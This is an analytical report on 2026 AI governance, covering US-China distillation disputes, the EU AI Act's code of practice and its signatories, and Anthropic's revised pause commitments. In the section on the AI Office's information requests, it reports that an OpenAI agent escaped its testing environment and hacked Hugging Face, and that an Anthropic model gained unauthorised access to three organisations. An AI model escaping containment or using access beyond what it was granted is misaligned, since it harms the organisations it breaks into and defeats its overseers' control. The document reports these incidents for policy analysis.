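ASIS International reported that an April 2026 White House memo alleged that foreign groups had used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and ways around safeguards to extract American models' abilities. That September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. China's foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations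 and smears*).

China's commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had made a similar argument to the US Commerce Department at talks in Chengdu in July. The officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

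They are right that the technique is common and not in itself illegal. Sequoia says that Western labs also train on the output of Chinese models. But Chinese labs offer many of their models for anyone to build on, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their output to develop competing models. If the White House is right about the use of thousands of proxy accounts to get around these restrictions, that is harder to defend as ordinary practice. The academic projects that Reuters found are too small and too open to show whether this happened.

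Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view seems more plausible, because distillation cannot copy all of a model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, and it does not easily explain how Kimi K3 could overtake Claude Fable 5 at anything. Distillation may still have saved Chinese companies a lot of time and money.

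### "If we slow down, China will not"

Opponents of a slowdown often appeal to Chinese competition. The argument needs four premises:

1. Chinese developers are close enough to overtake American ones that slow down.
2. They would keep going at full speed.
3. That would be more dangerous than if both countries kept racing.
4. No agreement could get both countries to slow down.

The first depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind American ones and both advance at the same pace. A three-month American pause would halve the lead, and a one-year pause would put Chinese developers six months ahead. The argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended halt than against a delay of a few weeks to finish safety tests.

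American chip controls may also slow Chinese developers' efforts to catch up. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Washington announced further restrictions in November. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* argues that Chinese labs have learned to work around the controls, so each new restriction achieves less. Chip controls alone are therefore not a reliable way to preserve a lead through a long pause.

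Proponents of this premise seldom mention how distillation complicates it. If Chinese progress depends mainly on distilling American models, a pause in American releases would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have no stronger models to learn from. Someone who attributes most of China's progress to distillation therefore has less reason to fear a pause than someone who credits Chinese engineers.

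Good evidence supports the second premise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would require cooperation with China. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research group Omdia, who said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

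However, a country can reject an American plan and still be open to a different one. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set the standards. Chinese officials also had no American slowdown to respond to. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, and a Chinese official could cite this as proof that America will not slow down.

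People who accept the third premise may have either of two fears. If they fear an accident or a loss of control, it matters whether Chinese developers are less careful. Their disclosure is poor, and Elmgren and colleagues judged China's safety research and policy far less mature than America's. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gave a failing grade to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

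Chinese safety work is also growing. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 the previous June, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Many of the research groups are at universities, so the papers give little evidence of what companies do. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a model framework with "red lines" that can trigger limits on developing or releasing a model, but commercial developers don't have to follow it. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in December, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow.

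Others mainly fear that an authoritarian government would hold the most powerful technology. Better safety work in Chinese labs does not address that fear, and might increase it by making the technology more dependable. People with this fear have to decide how much risk of catastrophe they would accept to keep an American lead.

Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September tested the fourth premise. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that neither agreed to slow anything down. Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control", while Trump still intended to outpace China. By October 2, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*,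 2026).

A reciprocal slowdown therefore looks unlikely soon. A narrower agreement on incidents or misuse is more realistic, but it also faces practical obstacles. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is responsible for testing models, deciding on their release and negotiating with China, and that authority in China is also divided among many agencies.

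Each country would also need to know whether the other was keeping its word. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation. Open weights would make part of verification easy, because American testers can download a Chinese model and check its safeguards themselves. But a promise to slow down would apply mainly to models still in training, which testers cannot download.

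## The EU code of practice: refusing a code that has a law behind it

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are, so a Chinese developer has the same legal duties there as OpenAI or Meta. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, as one accepted way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that refuses the code must still comply with the Act unless it stays out of the EU market.

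### The Act's duties and the code's three chapters

Every provider must document its model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

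The code's transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise, among other things, not to bypass paywalls when they collect training data. Both chapters are meant for all providers, while the safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must cover at least four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The company defines levels of risk for each danger, states which levels it will accept and may not release a model that exceeds the accepted levels. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model. Outside evaluators must normally test the model, unless it is similar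 to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but under the EU code companies give the documents to a public authority. They have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral, which never published the framework it promised in Seoul, could therefore satisfy the EU code without publishing a full framework.

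Companies also still choose their own thresholds. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers' own criteria partly determine what counts as compliance and even which models count as frontier models. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible but leave them to the companies.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The EU has since amended the Act, and the Council of the EU gave its final approval on June 29, 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). The amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to 2027 and 2028. They did not delay enforcement against providers of general-purpose models,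 as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) points out.

### What a signature is worth

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies get by proving compliance in other ways. Its 2025 guidance says companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

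| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | All that apply to its models | The same |
| Proof of compliance | Following the code | Other adequate means, which it has to explain |
| Requests for information | Fewer expected | More expected |
| Contact with the AI Office | Includes a signatories' taskforce that the office chairs | No place on the taskforce |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

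The maximum fine is the same whether or not a company signs the code, but the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets the amount. A signatory might therefore pay less than a non-signatory for the same violation.

Only signatories get these benefits, which are modest. Under the guidance, non-signatories are also expected to compare their own measures with those in the code, for example in a gap analysis. A company that refuses to sign may therefore still have to study the code in detail and explain each difference.

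Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives a similar account in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He says that in practice the office expects a company either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". If he is right, the code is also the standard for companies that rejected it.

### Signing, half-signing and refusing

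OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three chapters. Some of them probably had to change little. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety frameworks, so their signatures are weak evidence that the code changed their conduct. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety and transparency work matched the code.

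xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were overreach. The Commission's page states that xAI must meet its transparency and copyright duties through "alternative adequate means". So xAI is a signatory for one chapter and a holdout from two. It accepted the chapter on safety, where the release of Grok 4 had shown its record to be poor.

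Meta refused the whole code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code creates legal uncertainties for developers and includes measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). The Commission replied that Meta would have to show compliance by other means and might face closer scrutiny.

The code's text contradicts Kaplan's second complaint. In a passage that the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes, it describes the code as guidance on existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". But Kaplan has a point about the detail. The Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, though the articles that set out this duty do not say that outsiders must do some of the testing. They require prompt incident reports but do not set a two-day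 deadline. A company could reasonably believe that it can obey the Act while doing less than the code requires. The Commission can answer that nobody has to sign, and that companies wanting certainty about what officials will accept need this kind of detail.

The complaint about legal uncertainty is less convincing, because by not signing, Meta has to work out for itself what the AI Office will consider adequate. Signing carries a different legal risk, since officials can hold a signatory to dozens of specific promises, and Meta may have preferred to argue over the Act's general wording. It does not object to every commitment, as it signed the 2026 White House accord, which has no penalties.

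### Fewer names, same coverage

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, as Kroet (2025) reported on August 1, 2025. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September the number had fallen to 21.

Eight names, a quarter of the list, had gone, but no major developer had joined or left. The eight were little-known companies such as Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and the one new signatory, AI Studio Delta, was also little known. The Commission's page does not explain the changes. If the departed companies never trained a general-purpose model, their signatures had never applied to any model.

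Even the shorter list is a poor guide to the safety chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and perhaps one or two others probably have models capable enough for the chapter to matter. The list also includes IBM, the Italian telecoms company Fastweb and several small European start-ups. xAI trains frontier models and has accepted the safety chapter, but it is not one of the 21.

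Meta is the most prominent company missing from the list of signatories. Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent, are also missing. Companies that stayed out of the Seoul commitments had no obligation at all, but any of these companies that offers a model in the EU still has to obey the Act.

### Who received the Commission's questions

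The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described two sets of questions in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The first went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The second, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

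Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the office had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. This would favour signatories if signing led to closer contact, which is one purpose of the taskforce. But a holdout that answered informal questions could presumably avoid a formal request too. There is no public evidence that the office chose companies because they had refused the code.

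The first companies that officials publicly confirmed as targets of information requests were full signatories. In October, Virkkunen said the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the office found the documents insufficient.

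Signing therefore did not protect either company after a serious incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that it is still disputed whether the law applies to these incidents. The Act regulates models on the EU market, so it may not cover OpenAI's agent, which was still being tested.

The Commission can evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, restrict or recall the model. Refusing an information request is itself punishable, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and so is giving false or misleading answers. Before ordering a measure, the Commission would normally hold talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A holdout could therefore still end up with binding commitments, though it would have negotiated them itself.

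None of these stronger measures has yet affected holdouts differently from members, and there is no public record of a fine. The procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The draft would apply equally to Google, which signed the code, and to Meta, which did not.

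### Training summaries from signatories and holdouts

The public cannot compare how well signatories and holdouts meet the Act's safety duties, because most of the evidence goes to the AI Office in confidence. But the Act separately requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and signing the code does not fulfil that duty.

Compliance was slow at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish them began. None came from a major provider, though many had released updated models, so the big signatories were doing no better on this duty than Meta.

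By December 2 the same researchers' project, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 and graded 64 for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people such as copyright holders can find and act on it). The table shows the grades of some larger companies.

| Company | Signed the code | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
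|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | No | 2 | C+ to B | C+ |
| Google | Yes | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| OpenAI | Yes | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Yes | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | No | 3 | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | No | 4 | C | D to D+ |
| DeepSeek | No | 1 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Yes | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to its grade. Meta scored the same as Anthropic on most models, and Nvidia scored higher than either. DeepSeek did badly, but the only F went to a summary from Microsoft, a full signatory. The best grades went mostly to small European developers, only some of which signed.

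The lab also lists 46 models, all from signatories, that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. The lab calls the list preliminary and may have looked hardest at companies that signed, so the list does not show that holdouts comply better. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu appear nowhere on the lab's page.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its Muse Spark model shows how little a company can disclose while still filling in the form. Meta says it trained on public posts from Facebook and Instagram and on people's interactions with the AI model. It lists no websites in the field for the most relevant ones it crawled, and refers readers to its page for web developers instead. It answers "No" to the question of whether it has signed the code.

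The rise from five summaries to 80 suggests that the prospect of enforcement led both signatories and holdouts to disclose more. Some of the increase reflects new models, and Meta had filed by July, before the Commission could fine anyone. But no major signatory had published a summary by January, even though the Commission had supplied the template in July 2025.

### Products delayed in Europe

A company that dislikes the rules could keep its models out of the EU. In 2024, before the code existed, Meta said it would do this with future multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) because of European privacy law, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*.

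Meta has not followed that course since refusing the code, at least with its main models. The training summary lists April 8, 2026 as the date Muse Spark entered the EU market. Meta's personal agent, also called Muse, reached the United States on September 8, the United Kingdom in November and the EU in December, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). The article does not attribute the three-month EU delay to the AI Act. The UK also had to wait, although the Act does not apply there, and Meta has other disputes with European regulators.

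### What a holdout can still save

In the ten-firm game, a company that stays out of a large group saves 10 and loses 3, so it ends up 7 ahead. If the law requires it to take the same precaution anyway, that gain disappears, and the company is slightly worse off than a signatory because it has to prove compliance in its own way.

Suppose, though, that the AI Office accepts a cheaper precaution that costs 6 and does 60 percent as much good. The holdout then saves 4 and loses 1.2, which leaves it 2.8 ahead before the extra paperwork. If the paperwork costs 1, the holdout still gains 1.8 by staying out. The law therefore removes the whole gain only if officials can tell weaker precautions from equivalent ones and reject the weaker ones.

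That takes expertise and time. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By comparison, INPO sends about 20 people to inspect a single nuclear site. The AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies in its first month. It can hire outside help, but it can hardly examine every provider as closely as INPO inspects a site.

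The possible fines partly make up for this. Three percent of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion would be nearly $5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Even a small chance of such a fine gives Meta a reason to take the Act seriously. The threat is much weaker for a developer with little revenue or property in Europe, because the Commission, like California, might struggle to collect anything from it. A recall would not work either if that developer has published its model's weights.

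The visible consequences of refusing have so far been mostly paperwork for Meta. It has the same duties as Google, publishes summaries about as thin as Anthropic's, and sells its models in the EU. The Commission has not publicly announced any action against it under these rules. What Meta saves by refusing, if anything, depends on whether its confidential safety measures are weaker than the code's, which only Meta and perhaps the AI Office can know.

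## Anthropic's dropped pause commitment: promises that depend on competitors

A company has to meet the AI Act's duties whatever its competitors do. In 2023 Anthropic voluntarily promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its commitment to wait now depends on its rivals.

### From a promise to a recommendation

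Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorts safety precautions into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Models with more dangerous abilities need stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models were at risk of becoming too dangerous for its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

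In a footnote, Anthropic said that even if other companies' models already posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. It made one exception, for an "extreme emergency". If, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

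The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), widened the exception, again in a footnote. The exception no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic might lower its requirements if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, but it did not promise to consult governments first.

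Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do. The two differ little for dangers the company already guards against, but widely for more advanced models.

| Type of model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Can help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
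| Can automate or greatly speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour and published risk reports | Security that would probably stop even well-resourced thieves, and a strong argument that neither insiders nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the measures in the right-hand column on its own. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place. The change affects what it will do about more dangerous models. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Now it starts from a lower standard and will raise it if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

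### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the world could end up less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

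The total danger depends on every developer, but how much one company's pause reduces it depends on the type of danger. If somebody wants help with a weapon and can get it from a rival's model, Anthropic's pause prevents little. A pause can still reduce the risk of accidents, whatever rivals do. If ten developers each run an independent 1 percent risk of losing control of a model and one of them pauses, the combined risk falls from about 9.6 percent to 8.6 percent, even if the other nine change nothing.

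Whether the least careful developers would set the pace depends on how far behind they are and how they respond. A developer with a long enough lead could pause briefly and still be ahead. In Gan's model of three labs, when one lab slows down alone, its rivals also slow down somewhat, so its restraint achieves little but does not backfire. A pause would increase the danger only if rivals sped up or used the time to overtake a more careful company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, believes this could happen. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that some companies close to the frontier, which he does not name, would treat a pause as an opportunity. Arguments that cite Chinese competition apply the same reasoning to foreign rivals.

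The claim about safety research is plausible for a long pause, because some dangers may appear only in the most advanced models. It is weaker for a short pause, because the company would still have its current models, staff and customers. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a plan to keep serving its partners during a pause. The claim also assumes that Anthropic's safety work does more good than its participation in the race does harm, which the policy does not measure. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same claim, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

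Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" and only looks likely enough to prepare for. It kept this wording in July 2026. The 2024 exception already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a careless rival caught up. The collective action argument supports having such an exception, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise before it needed the exception.

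Karnofsky gives a better reason for the change, saying it was mainly about correcting design flaws in the policy. Staff generally understood the next safety levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. The company was therefore under "enormous" pressure to conclude that its models had not crossed the threshold. He does not think it made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

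Security is a real problem, and Anthropic (2026) cites the research organisation RAND as saying that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But pressure on a company's own testers is also a reason to let outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic could have kept the promise and handed that decision to outsiders, though it says that no well-established organisations yet do this kind of review.

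Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted governments or other developers to act. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money. He points to a long period in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot convince anyone else that it is dangerous. Anthropic tightened its protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could not rule out the risk. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This is a good reason not to expect much from a pause at the first sign of danger, but it applies less to a pause after clear evidence has emerged. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances,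 but he doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a promise.

Karnofsky's view is in tension with Anthropic's official explanation, which calls the change a response to a collective action problem. He does not think of the race as a coordination problem and says it does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both held back, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. He may mean that some developers would rather race even if everyone else agreed to stop. If so, promises that depend on those developers' restraint will never take effect.

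### When Anthropic still promises to wait

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), numbered 3.4, took effect on July 8. Its Appendix A contains three competitor-contingent commitments.

| Situation | Evidence about rivals | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
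| Every competitor at that level is careful | Strong evidence that all those with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a "significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

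A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks set to accelerate further. Neither promise to delay applies to a less capable model, however dangerous it is in other ways.

The two promises also leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it is not in the lead and its competitors are not all careful. The gap is deliberate, since Anthropic describes this same situation when it argues against pausing alone. But it means that one careless developer can release Anthropic from its promise, however careful the others are.

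Anthropic itself judges whether any of this applies. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for interpreting the policy and normally decides with the chief executive whether to go ahead with a model. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report. For highly capable models, outside experts must review the report if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. These experts can publish their criticisms, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release.

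Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies. Karnofsky adds that it is hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He describes the three commitments as a statement of intentions and expects them to do little good or harm as written.

Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances. It made this explicit in April 2026, after readers found the wording of version 3.0 unclear (Anthropic, 2026). It now says it would "strongly consider" a pause even where Appendix A does not require one. Outsiders can hardly hold it to this, because the statement only describes an attitude.

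### OpenAI's exception and Google DeepMind's argument

When METR proposed these policies in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, it already suggested an exception for careless rivals. A developer could continue its work if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

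In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's new framework singled out this clause.

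OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the rival, which limits how far its standards can fall. If a rival's safeguards drop from 10 to 6 on some scale, OpenAI could go down to 7 but not to 5. But OpenAI decides what counts as comparable or meaningful, and a standard slightly above that of the least careful developer may still be poor.

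Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective action problem a year before Anthropic did. It argued that one developer's protection against theft benefits society much less if other developers are easy to steal from, so it urged all developers to tighten security together. A developer could also use this argument to excuse waiting for others to go first.

### Two companies watching each other

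Promises that depend on what a rival does can keep standards high or low. Suppose each of two developers gives up 4 units of benefit if it adopts strict safeguards, and its safeguards are worth 3 units to itself and 3 to the other. If both adopt them, each nets 2. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither does, both get 0.

They could each promise to start strict and relax only on clear evidence that the other has relaxed, or to start with basic safeguards and become strict only on clear evidence that the other is strict.

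| Promise | Each can see the other's safeguards | Safeguards are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Start strict, relax if the other does | Relaxing would take a company from 2 to 0 once the other followed, so both stay strict | Relaxing in secret would take a company from 2 to 3, so both are tempted |
| Start basic, tighten if the other does | Tightening would take a company from 0 to 2 once the other followed, so both can become strict | Tightening would take a company from 0 to −1, so both stay basic |

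The safeguards companies start with also matter when each can see the other's. Good security can take years to build, and the company that goes first loses money until its rival is convinced and catches up. If it doubts that the rival will follow, both keep basic safeguards. Two companies that start with strict safeguards can also end up relaxing them if one wrongly concludes that the other has already done so. It relaxes its own in response, and the other sees this and has reason to do the same.

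For its most advanced future models, Anthropic has moved from something like the first promise to something like the second. Its basic level still includes substantial safeguards, but developers currently see little of each other's precautions, and in the example the second promise achieves nothing under that condition. The first would work better as long as companies kept their word, because they would keep their safeguards in place when evidence was lacking. But an honest company would lose out if its rival cheated in secret, which is close to the risk Anthropic now refuses to take.

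Better information would make either promise more useful. Soy traders had a shared list of violating farms, and INPO's inspectors can compare one nuclear plant with another. AI developers have nothing similar. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which could show competitors what it does, but its commitments to match competitors' safeguards depend on what it can learn about them.

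### What the old promise achieved

Karnofsky believes the original policy changed Anthropic's conduct. To meet its own standard, the company had to make it much harder to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. This took work from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without something like the policy. He is an insider defending his own work, but his claim is specific and fits the safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025.

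The record on security is more mixed. In the same month, Anthropic amended the standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That may be right, but the amendment shows that Anthropic could relax a requirement just before it took effect.

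The new policy relies instead on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than a world record. Missing a goal would embarrass the company but not stop it from training a model. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by starting its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. As with the codes of Responsible Care, completing these activities does not show how much they reduced risk.

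### Judgments of the change

Williams and Freund disliked the policy at first but viewed it more favorably after studying it. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third option, mainly because they already thought a pause unlikely and would rather the company be honest than make a promise it would not keep. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it went ahead.

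They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys its most capable models. They add that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. That criticism is hard to answer, since the company itself argues it cannot solve the problem alone.

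Others had relied on the promise and lost trust in the company. Karnofsky replies that the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is true of the 2024 version, but the 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, and the footnote about other companies' models suggested the opposite. People were right to read the original as a promise to pause regardless of what ordinary competitors did. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One critic quoted in a comment on his essay had expected the company to weaken its commitments, and was more disappointed by what they saw as Karnofsky's evasion of responsibility over government regulation.

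Williams and Freund write that many people seem to have understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Those people may now doubt its new commitments too, and whether it regains their trust will depend on whether it follows the new policy. Because breaking a public promise can make a company's later ones less credible, developers have a reason to keep the promises they make. They also have a reason not to promise a pause at all, since no one can criticize a company for dropping a commitment it never made.

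### What other developers did next

Karnofsky hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies. Williams and Freund feared in March that some would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones. Meta loosened its framework in April. By July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found weaker commitments to pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

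The timing alone does not show that Anthropic caused any of this. OpenAI had added its exception for careless rivals the year before, and companies were already weakening promises in their frameworks in 2025.

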